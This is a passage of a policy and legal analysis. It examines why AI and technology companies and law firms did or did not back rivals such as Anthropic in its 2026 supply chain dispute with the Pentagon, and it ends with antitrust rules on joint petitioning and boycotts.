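Agencies seem more open to coalitions than courts are, at least on details. GSA could give each group part of what it wanted, such as a 25 percent cap on what a contractor owes for shutting down a system after the government ends an order for cause. A judge usually has to decide for one side. Commenters can also argue directly that a policy is unwise. The civil rights coalition could tell GSA that AI surveillance is dangerous and ask it to act, whereas Lin had said that the wisdom of Anthropic's restrictions was not for her to decide.

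Judges, unlike agency officials, don't work for the president, which is a large advantage for anyone in a dispute with him. Commenters got GSA to soften a clause that carried out an executive order, but they could not get it to disregard the order. Judge Lin, by contrast, blocked the president's ban on Claude outright. The agency is therefore the better target for a coalition that wants better contract terms, while one that thinks the government has broken the law will usually need a court.

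The Pentagon made the supply chain designation without notice and comment, and officials assembled the record without any outside evidence.

Suppose the Pentagon had instead proposed a general rule treating any AI company with usage restrictions as a supply chain risk, and had agreed to take comments. Small contractors could have explained that they can't tell which of their free software components were written with Claude. OpenAI and Google might have asked whether their own models' refusals would count. The Pentagon would have had to answer these comments or expect difficulty defending the rule in court.

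There are good reasons to let a secretary skip these steps. A real saboteur should not get months of warning, and a public comment period could expose what the government knows about a threat. Those reasons are much weaker when the supplier has stated its terms openly and is still negotiating over them, as Anthropic was on the morning it received the letters.

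## Why a company would defend a rival

When the government drops a supplier, competitors can win its contracts. A company that files a brief supporting that supplier pays lawyers to protect business it could take for itself, and it may anger the government. Companies still do this, for several possible reasons.

### What each motive predicts

| Motive | Reason to file | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
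| Fear of being next | The government could use the same power against the company | The rival's situation is unusual |
| Dependence on the rival's product | The company resells the product or has built on it | It can switch cheaply |
| The industry's reputation | The rival's defeat would make customers distrust the whole industry | The rival is at fault and the company can distance itself |
| Rules that burden competitors | The rule would cost the company more than others | The rule falls mainly on the rival |
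| A moral cause that also pays | Success would bring the company business | The cause stops paying |
| Pressure from employees | Staff who are hard to replace want the company to act | Staff are divided or afraid |
| Principle | The company thinks the government is wrong | The company thinks the government is right |

In 2002, the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described reputation as something an industry's firms share, like a common pasture. Outsiders can't easily tell the firms apart, so one firm's failure hurts them all. *Banks' Reputation Commons* recounts a study of brewing, which found that when one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighboring states. But where too many neighbors had bans, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole trade. An AI company might likewise gain customers when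 the government blacklists one competitor, but lose them if blacklisting becomes normal.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe a less friendly motive. A company can profit from anything that raises its competitors' costs, including regulation. This works even if no competitor goes out of business, because a firm with higher costs sells less and charges more. Competitors therefore have a reason to keep quiet when the government burdens a single company. But the same motive can lead a company to support a competitor's safeguards. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might praise a rival for doing so too, then ask Congress to require everyone to run the same tests, which would hurt smaller companies most.

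Moral and commercial supporters often want the same rule. Yandle gave the classic account in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he wrote while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. The title refers to laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists supported them for religious reasons, and bootleggers liked having no legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers did not have to argue for them in public. Yandle later called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though scholars had by then used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust and NAFTA. The theory is easy to apply after the event, since almost any moral campaign helps somebody's business.

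Employees have changed a company's position on military AI before. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

### A rule for deciding whether to file

Leaving principle aside, a company should file a brief for a rival if

q(pD − G) > c

where:

- q is the amount by which the brief raises the rival's chance of winning;
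- p is the chance that the government will do the same to the company if the rival loses, over and above the chance if the rival wins;
- D is the damage the company would then suffer;
- G is the profit the company would gain from the rival's defeat;
- c is the cost of filing, including legal fees and the expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 1 percent, p is 10 percent, D is $5 billion and G is $200 million. The rival's defeat would cost the company an average of $500 million (10 percent of $5 billion) and bring in $200 million, so the company is $300 million better off if the rival wins. A brief that raises the rival's chance of winning by 1 percentage point is worth $3 million to the company.

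Legal fees alone would rarely come to that much. But if the company also sees a 1 percent chance that filing would lose it $500 million in government business, the expected cost of retaliation is $5 million, and the company should stay silent. It would file only if it put its chance of being next above 14 percent.

The answer depends heavily on p. If p is 5 percent instead of 10, the brief is worth only $500,000, and below 4 percent the company is better off if the rival loses. Executives can't estimate p this precisely, so two companies in the same position could easily reach opposite decisions. They know just as little about q. Kearney and Merrill's regression implies a q of about 6 percentage points for a lone brief on the petitioner's side at the Supreme Court, which would make filing worth $18 million. A sixteenth brief probably adds much less than the 1 percentage point in the example.

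A trade association takes on most of the cost of filing (c). It has few government contracts of its own to lose, and each member pays a small share of the lawyers' fees. In the example, a company that would not risk $5 million to gain $3 million should be willing to let its association file. Members are not fully protected, because officials can often look up who they are.

The association also helps with free riding, which the economist Mancur Olson analyzed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If ten companies are in the position described above, a single brief costs $5 million and is worth $3 million to each of them, or $30 million in all. They would gain by filing together, but any company that filed alone would lose money. Even if filing cost only $2 million, each would prefer that another company did it, because the filer would gain $1 million and the others $3 million each.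 Olson argued that large groups overcome this problem mainly by coercion or by giving members something they can't get without contributing. Companies join trade associations partly for services such as advice and training, and their dues can then pay for briefs.

A government can retaliate against one signer much more easily than against several hundred, so the risk to each company falls as others join. That gives each company a reason to wait for others to sign first, and if they all wait, nobody signs.

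### Technology companies that backed competitors

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other companies signed a joint brief supporting Apple. Google makes Android, the main competitor to the iPhone's software, and could have hoped to win over Apple's customers. But the government was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789 that it could use against any of these companies, and it was already seeking similar orders for other phones. In the terms of the rule, p was high and G was small. The government dropped the case after someone else helped the FBI unlock the phone, so the court never ruled on the companies' arguments.

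Microsoft received similar support when it fought a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Ireland. Apple, Amazon, Verizon and AT&T backed it in the federal appeals court in New York, which ruled for Microsoft in 2016. The case is the clearest example of the reputation motive. Amazon competes with Microsoft to store other companies' data, but it had little to gain if Microsoft lost, because foreign customers who feared American warrants would have moved to European providers rather than to another American company.

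In 2019, WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, sued the Israeli company NSO Group for using WhatsApp's servers to send spyware to about 1,400 devices. NSO claimed foreign government immunity because its customers were governments. Microsoft, Google and Cisco joined a brief opposing that claim, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2021. The three companies had an interest in the case because spyware makers attack their products too. Filing cost them little more than lawyers' fees, since NSO had no contracts with them to cancel.

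The rule explains all three cases well, but principle would explain them too. Self-interest and principle would lead a company to different choices when filing is dangerous and the rival's customers are easy to poach.

### The law firms in 2025 and 2026

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms, most of which had worked for his opponents or on cases he disliked. One was Perkins Coie, which later wrote FIRE's brief supporting Anthropic. Under the orders, the firms' lawyers could lose their security clearances and access to federal buildings, and the firms' clients could lose government contracts. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) struck down the Perkins Coie order and wrote that no president had ever issued one like it. Other firms therefore had no past cases to help them estimate their own risk.

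Competitors could see what they might gain from a rival's trouble. After Trump issued an order against Paul Weiss, a large New York firm, its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that he had hoped the industry would rally to the firm, but that some competitors were "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys". Above the Law's *Details Emerge on How Paul Weiss Tried to Save Its Own Skin* (2025) objected that Karp had wanted other firms to take a public stand that he had not taken. Paul Weiss settled by promising $40 million in free legal work, and eight other firms made similar deals.

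Partners at large firms can leave and take their clients with them, so fear that a firm will collapse can make it collapse. The Yale law professor John Morley has compared this to a bank run, according to *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault* (2025). A lawsuit may not stop the run. Paul Weiss first planned to sue, but its leaders decided that winning would not solve their main problem (ABA Journal's *Paul Weiss leader cites potential 'existential crisis'*). The decision rule is weak here, because D should include only the damage that a court victory would prevent.

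On April 4, 2025, more than 500 law firms backed Perkins Coie in a joint brief. None of the 20 largest signed, according to The Daily Beast's *504 Law Firms Back Lawsuit Against Trump's Executive Order*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Over 500 Law Firms Challenge Trump's Attack on the Rule of Law* (2025) lists only eight signers from the top 100. Trump had already acted against three of the eight, Covington & Burling, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale, so they had an interest in the outcome. A fourth, Susman Godfrey, received an order five days after the brief. Trump cited the firm's election cases as the reason, and the timing alone can't show that signing the brief played a part.

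Lawyers at large Atlanta firms that stayed out gave The Atlanta Journal-Constitution several reasons, including disagreement among partners, harm to clients with government contracts and fear of Trump's anger. One asked, "Why put a spotlight on yourself when you don't have to?"

The decision rule explains the large firms' silence better than it explains the small firms' signatures. One more name on a list of 500 adds almost nothing to the chance of winning, and most of the signers were unlikely ever to receive an order themselves. Many of them probably signed on principle. Mike Terry, a senior partner at Bondurant Mixson & Elmore, a smaller Atlanta firm whose founder was a famous civil rights lawyer, called signing "an identity moment" for the partners. But signing also put little business at risk for a firm with few clients who sell to the government, and it could be good publicity. Foley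 Hoag, one of 14 signers among the country's 200 largest firms, issued a press release saying it had done the right thing.

All four firms that sued won in the trial courts, and the government appealed. In April 2026, 842 firms signed a new brief in the D.C. Circuit, about 60 percent more than the year before. But the four victories had evidently not reassured the largest firms. Only a handful of the 100 largest signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Firms’ Allies Shield Lawyer Names in Court* (2026), and Fenwick & West, which had signed in 2025, did not.

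Individual lawyers who were afraid to take part openly found a safer way through groups, as the company in the example does through its trade association. More than 100 partners signed a 2025 brief by Law Firm Partners United under their own names. In 2026, the group claimed more than 880 members at the 200 largest firms but named only the lawyer who represented them. More than 800 current and former in-house lawyers also filed anonymously, as General Counsels United. More than 70 general counsel signed a separate brief by name, but most of them no longer worked at their companies. The in-house lawyers also had the motive of dependence, because companies like theirs hire the targeted firms.

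### Telling principle from interest

Filing at a cost is some evidence of principle. By the rule, a company that files when c is greater than q(pD − G) must be getting some other benefit. Outsiders can't see these numbers, though, and a company may accept a high cost because its own stake is even higher. WilmerHale took a risk by opposing the president, but it was also fighting an order against itself. The cost is better evidence of principle when the company has no similar dispute of its own.

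It also matters whether the company defends what its rival did or only the rival's right to fair treatment. Any supplier benefits if the Pentagon has to give notice before blacklisting a company, so a supplier can argue for notice without caring about autonomous weapons. *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (Eimer, Solberg and colleagues, 2026) went further and defended the practice of representing unpopular clients, for which Trump had punished the firms. According to the brief, John Adams lost more than half his practice after agreeing to defend the British soldiers charged over the Boston Massacre. Defending the rival's conduct is stronger evidence of principle than omitting that defense is of self-interest, because the lawyers may have thought the judge needed only the narrower argument.

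A more demanding test is whether the company adopts the same limit itself. Eimer and colleagues cite a Reuters count of lawsuits against federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. The 50 highest-earning law firms represented plaintiffs in almost 9 percent of these suits during Trump's first term, but in only about 3 percent in the first months of his second. A firm that praises the representation of unpopular clients but turns them away fails the test. Small firms have done better. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes them as less fearful of retribution and as taking on an outsize share of cases against the administration. WhatsApp passed the test too. It supported Apple in March 2016, and the next month it finished extending end-to-end encryption, which prevents even WhatsApp from reading messages, to all its users. It had started that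 work in 2014, so it was already committed to strong encryption when it supported Apple.

This test is especially useful for AI safeguards because a company that adopts its rival's limit gives up the commercial advantage of selling without it. If a second AI company refused to sell its models for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon could not replace the first company with the second for that purpose. The second company would also become a more likely target. A company that defends a rival's limit while selling the government an unrestricted product keeps the commercial advantage.

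The last test is whether the company holds its position when that becomes inconvenient. While Microsoft's Irish case was before the Supreme Court, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook supported a bill called the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. It requires American providers to hand over data in response to a valid warrant wherever they store it, and lets them object in some cases when foreign law forbids it. The Court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Microsoft had long argued that Congress should settle the question, so its support for the law was consistent. Still, the companies' support suggests that they cared more about clear rules than about keeping American warrants out of Ireland.

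### Whether motive should matter to a court

Few companies would pass every test, and mixed motives are normal. People in a company act for different reasons, and a manager who wants to take a stand on principle usually has to give colleagues and investors a business reason too. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Strike Down Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (2026) combines both kinds of reason. Zac Morgan, a lawyer at this pro-business group, said that "Markets and Madison point in the same direction", meaning that commercial interests and the Constitution both counted against the orders. A coalition may last longer if its members have both motives, because principle can keep a company in when the commercial case weakens, and commercial interest can keep it in when its leaders change.

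A company's motive, like an amicus's funding, matters to a judge mainly when the company offers facts she can't check. Even then, she can consider its contracts and investments without deciding whether its executives are sincere, which she has no good way to find out. A financial stake may also be why the company knows the facts. A reseller of Claude, for example, benefits from Anthropic's survival and also knows which of its customers have canceled.

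Legislators and agencies have more reason to ask about motive because they write the rules, and a commercial ally will try to influence the details. The bootleggers wanted liquor stores closed on Sundays, but they did not want people to drink less. When an AI company supports a mandatory safeguard, officials should check whether the draft exempts the company's products or requires paperwork that only large companies can afford.

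## How AI companies acted when a rival was punished

Anthropic's competitors stood to gain when the Pentagon blacklisted it. Newsday reported in March that military officials were looking to move Anthropic's classified work to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. All three agreed to supply the Pentagon on the "all lawful" terms that Anthropic had refused. None of them filed a brief in its own name in the D.C. Circuit for either Anthropic or the government.

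### Which companies signed a brief

Some news reports credited companies with briefs they had not signed. Gizmodo ran the headline *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, but the signers were 37 individual employees, as the article itself makes clear. A BBC report, reposted by MyJoyOnline, listed Google, Amazon and Apple among the companies that had publicly backed the lawsuit. The evidence was a brief signed by Chamber of Progress, which those companies help fund.

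None of the five signers of FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), the later version of that filing, is a company. Chamber of Progress also tells readers not to draw the BBC's conclusion. According to its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and it does not speak for any of them.

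Membership means a little more for the four trade associations that filed together, one of which is TechNet. OpenAI is a TechNet member, and Kent Walker and David Zapolsky, the top legal officers of Google and Amazon, sit on its executive council, so they were at least in a position to object. But TechNet has also announced Anthropic as a member, which the associations did not mention in introducing themselves to the D.C. Circuit. They disclosed that only "amici, their members, or their counsel" had paid for the brief, which would be true even if Anthropic's dues had helped. The omission matters to anyone treating the brief as the view of a whole industry, because one of the four groups was defending its own member.

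The BBC called Meta a holdout, partly because it had left Chamber of Progress in 2025. Yet Briefly's *Tech industry rallies behind Anthropic in Pentagon fight* lists Meta among the companies that the trade associations represent. Counting dues paid to a trade association as support would therefore make Meta a supporter, contrary to the BBC's description.

### Microsoft

Microsoft did sign, telling Judge Lin that it builds Anthropic's technology into products it supplies to the Pentagon (Microsoft, 2026). Hegseth had given his own department six months to stop using Claude, but the designation bound contractors at once. Microsoft said it would have to check its contracts and rebuild products immediately, and that this might hamper troops "at a critical point in time".

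Microsoft asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency halt, covering existing contracts. It did not ask Judge Lin to strike down the designation, and it made no free speech argument. It wrote that the most important reason for a pause was to let Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiate, and it cited the deal OpenAI had just signed as evidence that they could reach one. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to favor that kind of deal.

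Microsoft also wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control". The Associated Press reported this as support for both of Anthropic's limits, but Microsoft's second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's. A drone that chose and struck a target by itself in a war that people had started would break Anthropic's limit but not Microsoft's. Microsoft added that the government accepted its position, but Microsoft did not promise to put either limit in its own contracts.

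Self-interest explains nearly all of the companies' behavior. Microsoft depended on Claude and feared similar treatment, warning that the Pentagon might use such designations as "an expansive tool" in other contract disputes. Still, as a major military supplier, it took an avoidable risk by filing alone the day after Anthropic sued. Its law firm, Crowell & Moring, also represented the trade associations in the San Francisco case, as the cover of CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026) shows, so Microsoft could have left the filing to them.

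The sentences on surveillance and war are the best evidence of another motive, because the argument about contractors is complete without them. They may have been meant as much for Microsoft's staff as for the judge. A letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* had called on the leaders of Microsoft, Google and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances.

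### The trade associations

The four associations are TechNet, CCIA, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Three of them, with the Business Software Alliance, wrote to President Trump on March 4, five days before Anthropic sued. Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes them as representing Google and Apple, among others. Google could let a group it belongs to complain to the president without signing the letter itself.

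The trade associations mainly defended predictable contracting. In CCIA's *Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit that March, they warned that federal buying would become "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law". They argued that companies pay for security clearances and certifications because they expect the government to follow its own rules.

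In their longer April brief, which came closer to the substance of the dispute, the Industry Trade Associations pointed out that Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to buy commercially available products where practicable, normally on commercial terms. Anthropic's usage policy is one of those terms, so the argument indirectly protects the two restrictions, just as it would protect a warranty clause or a limit on liability. The associations never said whether the restrictions were wise, and an industry statement quoted by Briefly conceded that the government may contract "on whatever terms it prefers".

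The associations did give the judges useful facts about the burden on their members. A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave contractors 180 days to certify compliance, but members reported that officials were demanding action within days or weeks. Some members said that replacing Claude would take at least six months. The associations also asked whether a cloud platform that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models could keep selling Claude to customers with no link to the government. That question affected Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run such platforms, though the brief did not name them.

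The associations kept to this position after losing. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the September ruling "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). His complaint was again about procedure. Self-interest alone explains what the associations did, and they barely claimed any other motive. They would have had the same reasons to file if Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over price.

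### OpenAI

On February 27, hours before the blacklist, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits on military use. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) observed that this could make Anthropic harder to replace, but by that night OpenAI had agreed to replace it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent the weekend defending the company's deal with the Pentagon and criticizing the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He called the designation "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it, according to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that it did not consider Anthropic a supply chain risk and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic.

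OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows use "for all lawful purposes", with some limits. The published wording bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the department can change its own policies whenever it likes. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. Bullock did not think the published wording guaranteed that, at least for weapons.

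The limit on surveillance in OpenAI's Pentagon contract became stricter after the deal. At first the contract prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, admitted that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial data sets. Critics attacked that gap, which had also been a sticking point in Anthropic's talks. On March 2, OpenAI published an addition barring deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. The Intercept (2026) called the company's messaging that week "muddled", but the new language is a real concession.

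The addition still falls short of what Anthropic wanted. It covers only deliberate surveillance, while Amodei had worried that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI's employees had pushed for more, and many had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra contract language "window dressing". The March 2 changes came while critics were urging people to drop ChatGPT and after Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. This timing suggests that staff and customers together had some effect on the changes.

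OpenAI also used the moment to criticize Anthropic. It wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed" safeguards in their models for national security customers, and that its own deal had more protections than Anthropic's. OpenAI had a fair point, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on closed networks. OpenAI's models run in a cloud, where the company operates filters that can refuse a request, and its cleared engineers stay involved.

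That arrangement is also awkward for the Pentagon. Days before Michael told Lin that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, his department had signed with OpenAI, which openly kept the power to update the filters and block requests. OpenAI could have explained this to either court in a few pages. Instead, it published a statement on a website and Altman posted on X, neither of which the judges had to consider.

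Altman came close to explaining why OpenAI preferred a Pentagon contract to a brief supporting Anthropic. Asked whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what the law allows, he said that he did, and that it "clearly exposes us to some risk", according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). A brief might have slightly raised Anthropic's chance of winning, while the deal reduced OpenAI's own chance of being punished next and brought in new work.

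Self-interest therefore explains OpenAI's deal, its criticism of Anthropic and its absence from court. It explains less well why Altman publicly attacked the designation, which risked annoying the Pentagon, a new customer. He did have a commercial reason to speak, though, because he feared that the fight would hurt the whole industry and might lead the government to take over an AI company. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer Anthropic the same terms is harder to interpret. If the Pentagon had agreed, OpenAI would have faced a strong competitor again, but if Anthropic had accepted, nobody could have accused OpenAI of selling something its rival had refused to sell on principle.

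### Google

Google signed a deal on April 27 to allow its AI in classified military work, five days after TechNet and its partners filed their second brief. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the company amended an existing contract while its researchers were protesting. More than 560 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work.

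Google's deal with the Pentagon covers "any lawful government purpose". It contains language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but The Next Web describes these limits as advisory and reports that the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models.

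| | What Anthropic insisted on | What OpenAI agreed | What Google reportedly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General license | Lawful uses, minus two | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Advisory limit |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Advisory limit |
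| Control after delivery | None on classified systems | Runs its own filters in the cloud | Government can ask for changes to safety settings |

Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a Google spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But a supplier gives up very little by stating such a view when it has no veto over how its AI is used.

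Employee pressure has become much weaker since the Project Maven protest of 2018. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's leaders "dug in" this time, and that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Refusing would therefore have lost Google the business without denying the Pentagon anything.

One exception came in February, when Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Giving up possible revenue for an ethical reason is harder than issuing a statement, and the decision is more convincing because Google made it quietly and gained no public credit at the time. Google seems to distinguish between building a particular weapon and selling a general model, but it may not be able to tell whether customers on a classified network respect that distinction.

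Google's interest in Anthropic's case was also mixed. It competes with Claude, but it owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. An April headline in The Information's *Meta Employees Vie for AI ‘Token Legend’ Status* reports a 3.5-gigawatt deal for Google's chips. Google would want Anthropic to survive as an investment and a customer, but would also want Anthropic's military contracts. It served both aims, because its associations defended Anthropic while Google took the military work. Apart from the drone contest, self-interest explains Google's behavior as well as it explains anyone's.

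### xAI and the companies that stayed out

xAI accepted the "all lawful" terms before Google did, and it already had an agreement for classified use, as Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports. It had a strong commercial reason to leave Anthropic alone. It was a smaller competitor with a chance at the same contracts, and it had no conflict with the Pentagon of its own. Musk's interests later became more complicated. By May, a Fortune headline reported, Anthropic was renting his data center.

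Amazon's absence is harder to explain. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplies much of its computing power and resells Claude, so it had more to lose from the blacklist than Microsoft did. Yet Microsoft filed under its own name, while Amazon relied on groups. Amazon also sells cloud services across the federal government, and the potential harm from retaliation could have outweighed its stake in Anthropic. This explanation is a guess based on Amazon's business, and a different general counsel might have decided differently.

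A competitor that wanted Anthropic out did not need to file in support of the government, because the Pentagon was already making the case. Filing would also have meant asking a court to approve a power that the Pentagon could later use against that competitor. The September ruling made that power more threatening to companies that refuse the Pentagon's terms. According to CCIA, the judges held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused to change a contract, not because of its speech. A supplier that signs whatever the Pentagon proposes has little to fear from that reasoning, so the ruling gives companies more reason to sign, as OpenAI, xAI and Google did.

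### When the law would require safeguards

A company might defend Anthropic because it thinks AI should have certain limits, or because it thinks developers rather than officials should choose the limits. Companies with either belief would file the same brief against the Pentagon, but they would take opposite positions on a law that makes safeguards compulsory.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. The bill would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm.

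OpenAI, Google, Meta, TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. This was at least consistent with Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But in 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws, and offered voluntary cooperation in place of binding rules. The Information reported that in April 2026 OpenAI said auditing requirements might become necessary. OpenAI has been more willing to support safeguards in general than a particular law that would bind it soon.

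The associations told the D.C. Circuit that they cared about Anthropic's free speech claim because they often take part in cases about age checks, social media bans and government limits on how companies' algorithms choose content. Many of those cases challenge laws meant to protect users, and a ruling that the government can't dictate the design of an AI model would help the associations in those cases too. They are consistently defending the principle that companies should decide, which happens to benefit Anthropic's safeguards.

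xAI has used the same body of law. FIRE and its co-signers cite *X.AI v. Bonta*, the company's suit against California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they train on. That law requires disclosure and does not limit what a model may do, so the suit is weak evidence of hostility to safeguards. Musk had also surprised the industry in 2024 by saying that California should probably pass SB 1047, when most of his competitors were against it. On that occasion he was the unlikely ally.

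In 2023 Microsoft recommended licenses for the most capable AI models and for the data centers that run them. A license is a heavier burden on a small developer than on Microsoft, which also sells space in data centers. The proposal could therefore have helped Microsoft by raising its rivals' costs, though a company sincerely worried about dangerous models might well have suggested the same thing.

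Anthropic criticized the first version of SB 1047 and asked legislators to drop a new state agency and the power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators cut much of this, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not quite endorse it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Chamber of Progress, which later signed a brief supporting Anthropic, lobbied against SB 53, but the bill became law.

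David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favor it. The accusation has some merit, because Anthropic already published a safety plan and the law made its competitors do so too. But OpenAI and Google had published similar plans, so the law raised their costs very little. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the bill Anthropic backed was a poor way to burden small competitors.

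Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is stronger evidence that it acted on more than self-interest, because it put its Pentagon contract at risk and accepted a threat whose cost nobody could estimate in advance. Refusing also partly served its interests, since it gained admirers and app downloads, and some of its staff might have left if it had given in. Still, Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by self-interest alone than that of any other company here.

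How Anthropic would treat a competitor in the same position is unknown. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, so no AI rival had needed this kind of defense before. If the Pentagon blacklisted Google for withdrawing from the drone contest, Anthropic would have to decide whether to go to court for a company that competes with it, owns part of it and sells it chips, possibly while trying to win back the Pentagon's business.

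## What rival companies may lawfully do together

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other suppliers accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with one another to refuse them too, the Pentagon would have struggled to find a substitute. But the companies would have risked breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, because section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade.

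Some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, comparing an agreement's harm to competition with any benefits to competition. Anyone whose business or property suffers from an illegal agreement, including the federal government when it is the injured customer, can sue for three times the loss.

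### Asking the government together

In the 1950s, a group of eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and state officials against long-distance trucking. Some of the firm's material appeared to come from independent citizens' groups. The truckers sued and lost in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government to pass or enforce laws, even if the companies want to ruin a competitor. It extended the rule to lobbying executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) and to petitioning courts and agencies in 1972. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

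The doctrine makes motive almost irrelevant. The trade associations' briefs for Anthropic, their letter to President Trump and the joint comments on GSA's contract clause were all lawful requests, even if every company behind them cared only about its own sales.

Petitioning loses this protection if it is a sham, meaning that the petitioner wants to hurt a competitor through the process itself and doesn't care about the result. In the 1972 case, trucking companies had allegedly opposed their rivals' license applications whether or not they had grounds. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit can be a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. If the suit is that weak, the court then asks whether the motive was to interfere with a competitor. The briefs for Anthropic could not be shams under that test, since Judge Lin ruled for the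 company twice and Judge Henderson would have ruled for it too.

The Noerr doctrine protects companies' joint request to the government, but not any side agreement between them. If lawyers for two AI companies agreed, while drafting a joint brief, on which contract terms each would offer the Pentagon, the brief would not make that agreement lawful. The protection is less clear when companies jointly ask the government to change its terms as a customer. The federal appeals court in Boston held in 1970 that Noerr did not protect a seller's efforts to influence the specifications for public swimming pools. The Ninth Circuit later rejected a general exception to Noerr for commercial dealings with the government.

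### Refusing business together

The case closest to a joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people for fees paid by the city, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised the fees, which it soon did. The lawyers argued that they were petitioning the government and that better pay would give defendants better lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal per se. It distinguished the case from *Noerr*, in which railroads had asked for laws that would restrain trade, because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get a law passed.

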